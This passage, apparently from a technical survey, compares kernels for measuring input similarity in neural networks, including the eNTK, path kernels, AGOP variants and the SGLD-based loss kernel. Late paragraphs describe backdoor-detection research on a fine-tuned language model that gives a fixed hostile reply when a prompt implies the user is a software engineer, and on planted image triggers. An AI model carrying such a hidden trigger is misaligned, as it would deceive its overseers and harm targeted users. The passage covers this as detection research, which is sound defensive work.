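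Suppose only $W$ trains in the network above. A training step on the features (1, 2) in context 0 changes the first row of $W$. The output for the same features in context 1 doesn't change, so the ordinary eNTK is zero. But the hidden activation $z_1$ changes in context 1, and the corresponding entry of the global-state kernel is 5. A developer might want to know this because later training could make the network use $z_1$ in context 1 too.

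Reducing the larger kernel to one number per pair of inputs can make contexts harder to separate. If we add the entries that relate $z_1$ to $z_1$, $z_2$ to $z_2$ and the output to the output, the total between the two contexts is 5 + 5 + 0 = 10. Each input has a total of 15 with itself, so the cosine is 0.67, compared with 0 for the outputs alone.

$\mathcal{K}$, the part of the formula that takes little compute, can also miss the context completely. In this example, it contains only inner products of the features, which are 5 both within and between contexts. The selection appears in $\mathcal{P}$. In the study's experiments with a GRU, a type of recurrent network, $\mathcal{K}$ predicted the leading eigenvectors of the full kernel well, but this doesn't mean it can replace the full kernel for comparing contexts.

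The main experiment includes a simple context, an input that switches from 1 to 0 when the GRU has to reproduce a two-dimensional signal it has held in memory. With the usual initial weights, the hidden activity died away during the response period, and the kernel there was close to zero. Trained with gradient descent, this network learned only one of the three components of the target. A second GRU, whose initial weights kept its activity going, learned all three. The first network also learned the task when trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that enlarges updates in weakly represented directions, so it could represent the solution.

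The experiment is good evidence that a kernel can predict which part of a task gradient descent will fail to learn. It is weaker evidence about context, because it compares periods within one task rather than two ways of processing the same input. The transformer experiments, which used a single attention block with random inputs, showed that low-dimensional inputs restrict the changes over time that training can produce.

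### Which gates are open

A relu neuron acts as a gate that is open only when its input is positive. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, compare inputs by the gates they open. A path runs from one input coordinate through one neuron in each layer to the output. The output of a relu network without biases is a sum over paths:

$$f(x) = \sum_p x_{i(p)}\,A_p(x)\,v_p$$

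Here $x_{i(p)}$ is the coordinate where path $p$ starts, $A_p(x)$ is 1 if every gate on the path is open and 0 otherwise, and $v_p$ is the product of the weights along the path. Taking $x_{i(p)}A_p(x)$ as the feature for each path gives the neural path kernel:

$$H(x,x') = (x\cdot x')\,\Lambda(x,x')$$

The factor $\Lambda(x,x')$ counts the paths from any one input coordinate that are open for both inputs. In a fully connected network, it is the product over the hidden layers of the number of neurons active for both. If a network has two hidden layers, and two inputs share 3 active neurons in the first and 4 in the second, the count is 12. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) uses the count alone as an "overlap kernel".

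Rescaling a neuron by a positive factor changes the eNTK but not this kernel, because this kernel leaves out the weight-dependent matrix in Lebeurrier and colleagues' formula. For the earlier inputs P and Q, the cosine of the path features is 0.5 whatever the scale of the neurons.

The kernel also avoids the problem with saturated gates because it uses a gate's state and not its slope. If both features lie strictly between 0 and 1, a relu network can compute the switch as

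$$f = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - c) + \mathrm{relu}(x_2 + c - 1)$$

In context 0 only the first neuron is active, and in context 1 only the second. The count is therefore 1 for two inputs in the same context and 0 for inputs in different contexts.

Because the kernel leaves out the weights, it counts open paths whether or not they affect the output. Adding nine neurons that are always active but have output weights of zero doesn't change the function the network computes, but it raises the count between contexts to 9 and the count within a context to 10, so the cosine rises from 0 to 0.9. Depth causes the opposite problem, because similar inputs can get a low cosine in a deep network. If two inputs share 90% of their active neurons in each of ten layers, the cosine of the path count is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

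Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested how much of what a network learns is stored in its gates. They built a gated network from two copies of the same architecture, one that determines which gates are open and one that computes the output using those gates. They froze the gates at different stages of training and trained the second copy from random weights on images of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Gates from early in training gave worse accuracy than an infinitely wide network's tangent kernel, but later gates beat the kernel and matched ordinary relu networks.

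They conclude that almost all the learned information is in the gates. This may be too strong, because the second copy also learned from the labels. The experiment does show that trained gates are enough for a freshly trained set of weights to do well, so gates are a reasonable place to look for context effects, but the experiment didn't include a context.

The path kernel doesn't apply directly to language models, whose attention layers don't have on-off gates and whose neurons often use smoother functions than relu. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning across several domains, uses a coarser measure that works for these models. For each domain and layer, it lists the 10% of neurons with the largest average activation, ignoring sign. It then divides the number of neurons that two domains share by the number that appear in either list, and averages over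 layers. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two lists of 100 that share 50 neurons score 50/150, or 0.33, while randomly chosen lists would score about 0.05. But this measure compares whole domains, which someone has to define first, so two prompts with opposite instructions in the same domain contribute to the same list.

### A separate AGOP for each context

On the AGOP side, the simplest remedy is to average within groups of inputs instead of over the whole dataset. For a group $C_k$ of $n_k$ inputs,

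$$G_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in C_k} g(x_i)\,g(x_i)^\top$$

The overall AGOP is the average of these matrices, weighted by group size. In the switch network, grouping by context gives

$$G_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Unlike the overall AGOP, the two matrices show which feature the network uses in each context. They also distinguish the switch from the earlier function that has the same overall AGOP but uses both features in every context. For that function, each feature's diagonal entry is ½ in both contexts, and the off-diagonal entry relating the two features is ½ in one context and −½ in the other.

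Local matrices also give sensible distances within a context. In context 0, moving $x_2$ from 0 to 2 now gives a squared distance of 0, and moving $x_1$ from 1 to 3 gives 4, whereas the overall AGOP gave 2 for both. Distances within a rare context don't shrink either, because the entry for $x_2$ in $G_1$ is 1 however few inputs belong to context 1.

With a separate matrix for each context, no single distance applies to inputs from different contexts, so a researcher has to compare the matrices themselves. The cosine similarity between $G_0$ and $G_1$, with each flattened into a vector, is 0.8 because both have a large entry for the context variable. It drops to 0 when that variable is left out. Each context also needs enough prompts. For a network with one output, 20 prompts give a matrix with at most 20 nonzero eigenvalues, so at a layer with 640 activations, at least 620 eigenvalues would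 be zero just because the sample is small.

The smallest possible group is a single input. Its matrix $g(x)g(x)^\top$ has the squared derivative for each coordinate on its diagonal, which gives a simple attribution for that input. For the switch network, the diagonal is (1, 0, 1) at the input (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1) at (1, 2, 1). The cosine between two such matrices is the square of the cosine between the input gradients:

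$$\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(x')}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(x')\rVert}\right)^2$$

In the first section's network, the input gradients of A and C have a cosine of −1, but squaring them gives matrices with a cosine of 1, which removes the disagreement with the eNTK. But these per-input matrices don't help with saturated gates, because the derivative with respect to the context is still almost zero.

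### Learning the groups with a tree

The local AGOP requires groups, and xRFM finds them automatically. Beaglehole and colleagues designed it for tabular data in which different columns matter for different rows. It builds a tree:

1. Train a recursive feature machine for one round on a random sample of the data, and take the leading eigenvector $v$ of its AGOP.
2. Compute $v\cdot x$ for every example, and split the data at the median.
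3. Repeat on each half until every group is below a maximum size, typically 60,000 examples.
4. Train a separate recursive feature machine on each final group.

A new input follows the same splits, and the machine for its group makes the prediction. In the earlier example with seven relevant coordinates, the machine on each side of the split along $x_0$ found the three features that mattered on that side.

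On the TALENT benchmark, xRFM had the lowest average error of 32 methods on 100 regression datasets and ranked third on 200 classification datasets. These results provide little evidence about local features, because TALENT's training sets range from 500 to 100,000 examples and the tree never splits a dataset smaller than its limit of 60,000. Beaglehole and colleagues also changed the kernel and added the option of using only the AGOP's diagonal, which could account for much of the improvement. A more relevant result is that splitting along the AGOP's leading direction worked better than splitting along random directions or the directions of greatest variation in the data.

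The tree can miss the boundary between contexts because it always splits at the median. Suppose $x_0$ is spread evenly from −1 to 4 and the relevant features change at 0. The first split is at 1.5, which leaves both contexts in the lower half. If the tree splits that half on $x_0$ again, the new split is at 0.25, and 80% of the lowest group belongs to one context. More splits would separate the contexts better but leave less data for each machine.

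A more serious problem arises when the context doesn't dominate the AGOP. If the gate is saturated, the context's entry is almost zero, so the leading direction is some combination of the two features. Splitting along that direction leaves both contexts equally common in each half, so the split doesn't separate them. Coding the contexts as −1 and 1 can also prevent the right split, because the switch network's AGOP then has no leading direction. The tree therefore separates contexts only when the fitted predictor changes steeply enough between them.

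### Finding contexts with the eNTK

For a language model, researchers can often label the contexts in advance, for example by the instruction in each prompt. But the model might process two labelled contexts in the same way, or process examples with the same label in several different ways. Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples before looking for circuits, which addresses the same difficulty.

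Fruit of Preterition proposes using the eNTK to find the groups. The method takes the absolute value of the cosine between the parameter gradients of each pair of inputs, and converts these similarities into the probabilities of a random walk between inputs. A set of inputs that the walk rarely leaves is a cluster. The number of clusters is the number of eigenvalues of the walk's transition matrix that are close to 1, before a clear drop.

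The next step is to compute a matrix over the weights within each cluster:

$$G^{w}_{k} = \sum_{i\in C_k} J(x_i)^\top J(x_i)$$

where $J(x_i)$ is the parameter gradient at input $x_i$, written as a row, or the Jacobian if there are several outputs. This matrix shows which weights affect the output together, much as the AGOP does for input coordinates. The post's author suspects that the matrix for the whole dataset looks tangled because it mixes contexts. A weight might work with one group of weights when the input is a handwritten 3 and with another when it is an 8. Groups of weights that appear in every cluster would then be general machinery, and groups that appear in only one would be specific to that context.

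The method finds both contexts in the switch network with separate weights, because the absolute cosine is 1 within each context and 0 between them, which gives the walk two eigenvalues equal to 1. Without the absolute value, two inputs in the same context would have a cosine of -1 if their outputs had opposite signs. But if the network computes the switch with a single shared weight, every absolute cosine is 1 and the method finds only one cluster. Clustering by the feature gradients would find the two contexts in both networks.

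The post reports no experiments and carries the note "Written with Claude". It proposes testing the idea by checking whether the matrices for individual clusters separate into groups of weights more cleanly than the matrix for all the data. Clustering alone could produce this result. Suppose a network has two weights, and its parameter gradients have length 1 and point equally often in every direction. The average matrix has eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5. If we divide the inputs by which axis their gradient is closer to, the matrix for each half has eigenvalues of about 0.82 and 0.18. The weights now separate more cleanly, even though the data contain no contexts. A fair test would compare the improvement with what the same clustering produces in an untrained network or on random gradients.

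The author acknowledges that the result depends on how finely one divides the data, and suggests trying several numbers of clusters. A shared group of weights doesn't prove a shared computation, so the author also recommends disabling the group to check whether performance drops only in that group's context. For a model with 100 million weights, the matrix would have 10¹⁶ entries, so in practice a researcher would have to work with one layer at a time or avoid forming the matrix.

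The proposal is a response to the scale-aware interpretability agenda mentioned earlier, which uses a kernel's eigenvalues to decide how much detail to keep. The agenda calls for features that reflect context but doesn't propose a kernel designed to find them. Its general approach is to discard eigenvectors with eigenvalues below a cutoff, so that inputs that differ only along those eigenvectors become indistinguishable. The squared distance between two inputs under a kernel is

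$$K(x,x) + K(x',x') - 2K(x,x')$$

If $x_2$ has a variance of 0.01 instead of 1 in the switch network with separate weights, the eigenvalue for context 1 is a hundredth of the one for context 0. A cutoff between the two eigenvalues then reduces the distance between any two inputs in context 1 to zero. Cosine normalisation before the cutoff prevents this if the contexts are equally common, but a rare context would still have a small eigenvalue. The random walk avoids both problems in this idealised case, because each fully separate cluster has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, whatever its size.

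## What does the loss kernel measure by perturbing the weights?

The loss kernel compares two inputs by making many small random changes to a trained network's weights and recording whether the losses on the two inputs rise and fall together. Adam and colleagues define it as a covariance:

$$K(z,z') = \mathrm{Cov}_{w\sim p}\big[\ell(z;w),\,\ell(z';w)\big]$$

$z$ is an input together with its label, $\ell(z;w)$ is the loss on it at weights $w$, and $p$ is a distribution over weights near the trained weights $w^*$. Up to scale, an input's feature vector lists its losses at weights sampled from $p$, with the average of those losses subtracted from each.

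The eNTK describes the network at a single setting of its weights. Many other settings compute the same function, as with rescaled relu neurons, so some details of any one setting are arbitrary. Adam and colleagues therefore consider the whole region of weights whose total training loss $L$ is almost as low as that of the trained network:

$$W_\epsilon = \{\,w : L(w) - L(w^*) < \epsilon\,\}$$

They take this idea from singular learning theory, which studies statistical models in which different parameters can give the same predictions.

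### Sampling the low-loss region

Averaging over this region directly is impractical because it has as many dimensions as the network has weights. It can also contain other solutions, far from the one that training found. Adam and colleagues replace its sharp boundary with a gradual penalty on the loss, and add a Gaussian term that keeps the samples near $w^*$:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

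A larger $\beta$ keeps the loss lower, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps the weights closer to their trained values.

In the first section's network of squares, suppose the targets for A, B and C equal the current outputs of 1, 1 and 4. At the weights (1.1, 0.8), the losses are 0.005, 0.02 and 0.08. At (0.8, 1.1), they are 0.02, 0.005 and 0.32. The loss on C is always 16 times the loss on A, so their correlation is exactly 1. The loss on B varies independently of both. With $\beta = \gamma = 1$, a typical sample changes the first weight by 0.24 and the second by 0.71, because changing the first weight raises the total loss more than changing the second by the same amount.

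For a real network, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws the samples. It resembles ordinary training with added noise:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla_w \bar L(w) + \gamma\,(w-w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the step size, $\bar L$ is the average loss on a random batch of training data, $n$ is the size of the training set, and $\xi$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The procedure is:

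1. Start at the trained weights and apply the update repeatedly.
2. Discard the early steps.
3. After each later step, record the loss on every input of interest.
4. Repeat with several independent chains, then compute the covariances from all the recorded losses.

Inputs with very variable losses can dominate a covariance, so Adam and colleagues usually divide it by the two standard deviations:

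$$R(z,z') = \frac{K(z,z')}{\sqrt{K(z,z)\,K(z',z')}}$$

This correlation plays the same role as the cosine for the eNTK.

### The link to gradient kernels

The link appears when we approximate the losses near a minimum. Let $w = w^* + \Delta$, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The gradient of $L$ is zero at a minimum, so $L$ rises by about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$. The sampling distribution is then approximately

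$$p(\Delta) \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top(\beta H+\gamma I)\,\Delta\Big)$$

which is a Gaussian with covariance matrix $(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}$. The loss on a single example changes by about $\nabla_w\ell(z)\cdot\Delta$. The covariance of two such changes is

$$K(z,z') \approx \nabla_w\ell(z)^\top\,(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla_w\ell(z')$$

If $\gamma$ is much larger than every eigenvalue of $\beta H$, the matrix in the middle is nearly $I/\gamma$, and the loss kernel is proportional to the inner product of the loss gradients. For a network with one output, the loss kernel equals the eNTK multiplied by the two loss derivatives and divided by $\gamma$.

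If $\gamma$ is very small and $H$ is invertible, the kernel is approximately $\nabla_w\ell(z)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_w\ell(z')/\beta$. This is the form of an influence function, and we can derive it by asking how the loss on $z'$ would change if $z$ counted slightly more in training. Suppose we add $t\,\ell(z)$ to the training loss for some small $t$. The minimum shifts until the gradient is zero again, so $H\Delta + t\,\nabla_w\ell(z) = 0$. The shift is therefore $\Delta = -t\,H^{-1}\nabla_w\ell(z)$, and the loss on $z'$ changes by

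$$-t\,\nabla_w\ell(z')^\top H^{-1}\nabla_w\ell(z)$$

A gradient inner product predicts the effect of one more training step on $z$, while the influence function predicts the effect of training until the weights settle again. In a direction where $H$ is large, moving the weights would sharply increase the loss on the other training examples, so upweighting one example has little effect.

The linear approximation fails when the network fits its targets perfectly, because every loss gradient is then zero. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, derive the next term in the expansion. For half the squared error and a single output, it reduces to

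$$K(z,z') \approx \tfrac12\Big(\nabla_w f(x)^\top(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla_w f(x')\Big)^2$$

With strong localisation, the correlation is therefore the square of the eNTK cosine. A cosine of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.25, and a cosine of −1 gives a correlation of 1. The sign of the cosine doesn't affect the correlation because the loss rises whichever way an output moves from its target.

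### Why the inverse Hessian changes the emphasis

For squared error near a good fit, $H$ is approximately $J^\top J$, where the rows of $J$ are the parameter gradients over the training set. The eNTK matrix is $JJ^\top$. Leaving out the loss derivatives, the weighted version is $J(\beta J^\top J+\gamma I)^{-1}J^\top$, which has the same eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue $\lambda$ by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta\lambda+\gamma}$$

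The table applies this to A, B and C, whose eNTK has eigenvalues 17 and 1, with $\beta = 1$.

| Kernel | Larger eigenvalue | Smaller eigenvalue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| eNTK | 17 | 1 | 17 |
| Weighted, $\gamma = 100$ | 0.145 | 0.0099 | 14.7 |
| Weighted, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.944 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Weighted, $\gamma = 0.01$ | 0.999 | 0.990 | 1.01 |

Lin notes that the inverse Hessian suppresses the leading directions of the Jacobian, and concludes that influence functions and the top eNTK eigenvectors are not directly related. In this idealised case, the loss kernel's eigenvalues keep the same order as the eNTK's, but weak localisation makes them almost equal to one another. Sampling noise can then mix their eigenvectors, so the leading ones may not resemble the eNTK's.

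This weighting could help with contexts that have small gradients. Suppose one direction in weight space has curvature 100 and another has none, with $\beta=\gamma=1$. Two inputs with loss gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98. The weighting divides the contribution of the sharp direction, where the gradients agree, by 101. It leaves the contribution of the flat direction, where they have opposite signs, unchanged, so the cosine falls to about −0.005. The weighting would amplify a meaningless difference in the flat direction just as much.

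Keenan and colleagues use flat directions to explain why loss correlations can expose a backdoor. A hidden rule has to leave ordinary predictions intact, so it should mostly use weight changes in flat directions, which barely affect the ordinary loss. They prove that a gradient confined to sharp directions has zero weighted inner product with one confined to flat directions, but these gradients would be perpendicular even without the weighting. The weighting matters when gradients have both sharp and flat components, which Keenan and colleagues expect in practice.

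### Addition and division in one network

Adam and colleagues first tested the loss kernel on a two-layer transformer they had trained on addition and division modulo 97. They expected zero covariance between tasks that use separate weights. In that case, the total loss and the squared distance in the Gaussian term are each a sum of two parts with no weights in common, so the sampler changes the two sets of weights independently.

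The kernel covered 10,000 inputs, half from each task. Covariances between inputs from different tasks were narrowly concentrated around zero, while those between inputs from the same task were much larger and more spread out. In a UMAP plot, which keeps similar points close together, the two tasks formed separate clusters. Divisions of zero, whose answer is always zero, formed a small third cluster.

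They also report that a single axis separates the tasks with an AUROC of 0.931. They computed this score from the first principal component of the expected rise in each input's loss when the weights change, rather than from the covariances. This rise measures how fragile the answers are. If division were more fragile than addition, the score could be high even if the tasks shared all their weights.

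The two tasks used separate vocabularies, so the addition token for 5 was different from the division token for 5. This makes the test easier, because each task has its own rows in the embedding table, and a method that only counted shared tokens would also find no similarity between the tasks. Such a method could even find the third cluster, because divisions of zero share both the dividend and the answer. Two different divisions normally share at most one of their three numbers in the same position, since any two of the numbers determine the third.

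The result isn't trivial, because both tasks use the same attention and hidden layers, and changes there could have affected both losses together. But Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the network's mechanisms for the two tasks are separate. They also doubt that large networks usually keep mechanisms in disjoint sets of weights. A harder test would use the same number tokens for both tasks and indicate the operation with one extra token. An untrained network would be a useful baseline for either test.

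### ImageNet and the WordNet hierarchy

The larger experiment used Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Adam and colleagues computed correlations between 10,000 validation images and compared these correlations with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy in which a fox terrier is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal.

The map of correlations had one large region for animals and another for things, with fruit and vegetables between them. Dogs, primates, birds and insects had their own areas. To measure how well the correlations matched WordNet's categories, Adam and colleagues found each image's 30 nearest neighbours from other classes. These neighbours shared a WordNet category with the image more often than expected by chance, and the effect was stronger for images with more specific labels.

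The image experiment excluded neighbours from the same class because noise in the network's last weight matrix makes the losses of all images with the same label rise and fall together, whatever the images contain. After ten SGLD steps on an untrained network, this confound alone was enough to recover the labels perfectly. The description of the arithmetic experiment doesn't mention a similar correction. About one pair in 97 within each task has the same answer, so the confound may account for some of the large covariances there.

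Excluding identical labels still leaves related ones, such as similar breeds of dog. These breeds look alike, and a classifier often gives them similar scores, so a comparison of activations or outputs might also match WordNet's hierarchy. Without such a baseline, the experiment shows that the loss kernel finds sensible structure, but not whether simpler comparisons would find the same structure.

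With $\gamma = 100$, an image's neighbours tended to have similar colours, while with $\gamma = 1{,}300$ they were more likely to belong to nearby WordNet categories. The kernel changed little for $\gamma$ between 900 and 1,500. Increasing $\gamma$ strengthens localisation, which brings the loss kernel closer to an inner product of loss gradients, so the match with WordNet may not depend on the larger perturbations that distinguish the two methods. But kernels with small $\gamma$ also needed more samples to converge, so sampling error could explain part of the difference between the results at low and high $\gamma$.

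In another experiment, Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 training images the wrong labels, which forced the network to memorise them. The average variance of the loss was 2.14 for these images and 1.11 for the others, and ranking images by this variance detected the mislabelled ones with an AUROC of 0.958. Memorised answers seem to need more precise weights. The correlation $R$ divides by these variances, so $R$ alone doesn't contain this information.

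### Does it avoid the eNTK's problems?

The loss kernel reduces the eNTK's dependence on how a network scales its weights, but it doesn't remove it. Take a single relu neuron with input weight $u$ and output weight $v$, and training inputs whose squares add up to 1. Set $\beta = 1$ and leave out the loss derivatives. The weighted kernel of the input 1 with itself is then

$$\frac{u^2+v^2}{u^2+v^2+\gamma}$$

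With $\gamma = 0.1$, changing the weights from (1, 1) to (3, ⅓) raises this value only from 0.95 to 0.99. With $\gamma = 100$, it rises from 0.020 to 0.083, almost as large a relative change as in the eNTK. The value depends on the parametrisation because the Gaussian term measures distance in raw weights. That term can't simply be dropped, since the weights that satisfy $uv = 1$ form an unbounded curve along which the loss never rises. Adam and colleagues suggest that a version defined for unlimited data might not depend on the parametrisation, but they don't construct one.

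Like the eNTK, the loss kernel measures whether the network uses the same weights for two inputs, not whether it uses the same features. For example, when the switch network's targets equal its trained outputs, the correlation between (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 1) is 0 if each feature has its own weight and 1 if the features share a weight.

Finite changes to the weights could in principle reveal mechanisms that don't show up in gradients, such as a saturated gate, but in practice the changes are small. The Gaussian term limits a typical change in a single weight to about $1/\sqrt\gamma$, which is 0.016 for the ImageNet experiment and 0.006 for the arithmetic one. The gate in the earlier example had a weight of 20, so it would stay saturated in every sample.

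Curvature may also have had a limited effect in these experiments. The inverse Hessian appreciably reduces a direction's weight only if the curvature of the average loss exceeds about $\gamma/(n\beta)$. This threshold was 200 for ImageNet and 60 for arithmetic. Measuring the curvature of both networks would show how much their loss kernels differed from ordinary gradient products.

The loss kernel is estimated from samples, so it has sampling noise that the eNTK doesn't. With $S$ independent samples, the estimated correlation between two unrelated inputs will be about $1/\sqrt S$ in size, and successive SGLD samples are not independent. The arithmetic experiment used 24,000 samples, 800 from each of 30 chains. Under the update above, the pull towards the trained weights removed only 0.3% of a displacement per step, so in flat directions the samples stayed correlated for hundreds of steps,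 and the 24,000 samples were equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

The amount of computation depends on the number of samples and the number of inputs. For ImageNet, 7,500 samples and 10,000 images required 75 million evaluations of the network, not counting the sampling. The whole computation took three hours on four A100 graphics processors. The method doesn't require storing a Jacobian, and the number of outputs hardly affects the amount of computation because each input has a single loss.

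### Predicting the effect of training data

The loss kernel developed from the Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues. A classical influence function follows a single minimum as the weight on a training example changes. The Bayesian version follows the average of some quantity $\phi(w)$ over a distribution of networks. If example $i$ has weight $\beta_i$, the distribution is proportional to $\exp(-\sum_i\beta_i\ell_i(w))$ times a fixed prior, and differentiating the average gives

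$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]}{\partial\beta_i} = -\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi\,\ell_i]-\mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]\big) = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\phi)$$

If $\phi$ is the loss on another example, this is the loss kernel with its sign reversed. The formula is exact and doesn't require an invertible Hessian, which neural networks generally lack. Its prediction is for the average over the sampled networks, so applying it to ordinary training assumes that retrained networks behave similarly.

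Kreer and colleagues tested this by retraining a small image classifier 100 times on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They measured how well each method's scores predicted the resulting losses, and repeated the whole procedure five times. The Bayesian method matched EK-FAC, a leading approximation to classical influence functions that simplifies the Hessian layer by layer. Both did consistently better than the plain inner product of loss gradients, so accounting for curvature helped. However, the results varied a lot between repetitions, and Kreer and colleagues warn that the test may be unreliable.

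However, when Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, the Bayesian method scored 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the gradient inner product. All three had standard deviations above 0.1, but 0.110 was the Bayesian method's best result from a wide search over sampling settings. They attribute the low score to the difficulty of sampling in language models, which is plausible because a well-sampled covariance should approach the gradient inner product under strong localisation. They also perturbed only the attention weights, which may have left out useful information.

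The Bayesian method scales better to large models when there are few queries. On the small image classifier, EK-FAC was about five times faster. On the largest Pythia models in the comparison, with up to 2.8 billion weights, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster for a few hundred training sequences and 18 queries. EK-FAC needs a lot of computation before the first query, which is worthwhile only if there are many queries.

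The two methods sometimes gave opposite signs for an effect. For a photograph of a lemon, the Bayesian method indicated that training on oranges would help, while EK-FAC indicated that it would hurt. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right at different levels of detail, since training on oranges may help a network recognise fruit but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. A similarity score between two contexts could also depend on the level of detail.

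### Language models and changes during training

A language model has a separate loss for each token in a text, so the same samples can give correlations between individual tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found high correlations between "She" and the French "elle", between "3" and "three", and between "objectives" and "goals". The tokens in each pair differ, and because the sampler left the embedding table fixed, the correlations can't come from perturbing the embeddings of shared words. These selected examples are encouraging, but they don't show how often the method links unrelated words.

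*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker et al., 2026) describes each token in its context by a related set of covariances, which measure how giving that token more weight in the data would affect different components of the model. In Pythia-14M, grouping tokens by these covariances produced 510 interpretable clusters, including grammatical patterns, code and mathematical notation. Half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders. Two occurrences of the same word can fall into different clusters, so the method could separate contexts that can't be told apart by comparing words alone.

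Keenan and colleagues applied loss correlations to language models with two billion and eight billion weights. They compared each new prompt with a trusted set, using the loss on the model's own answer because the correct answer may be unknown. One fine-tuned model gave a fixed hostile reply when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer, and otherwise behaved normally. Loss correlations detected the prompts that triggered this reply much more reliably than methods based on activations did.

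In that test the answers also differed, so comparing outputs could have separated the two groups. The image experiments avoid this problem because an attacker planted a pattern that made a classifier give certain images the same label as genuine members of a class. The correlations still separated the two groups. This is the best evidence so far that the method can distinguish different reasons for the same answer. But the attacker added the second mechanism deliberately, and a difference that arises in ordinary training may be less pronounced.

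A correlation can also change as training continues. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small linear network to list the properties of animals and plants. While the network was first learning to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow". Later, while it was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" confirmed the pattern, and briefly removing an example had the largest effect when its measured influence peaked. A high correlation in a finished network therefore doesn't show that the two inputs helped each other throughout training.

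*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses the same kind of correlation at successive checkpoints to compare an original training response with a rewritten one. At each checkpoint, it evaluates both versions at the same sampled weights, so subtracting one correlation from the other should cancel some of the sampling noise. A researcher could compare two instructions the same way, by keeping the rest of the prompt fixed and measuring which version's loss correlates more strongly with the loss on a third prompt.
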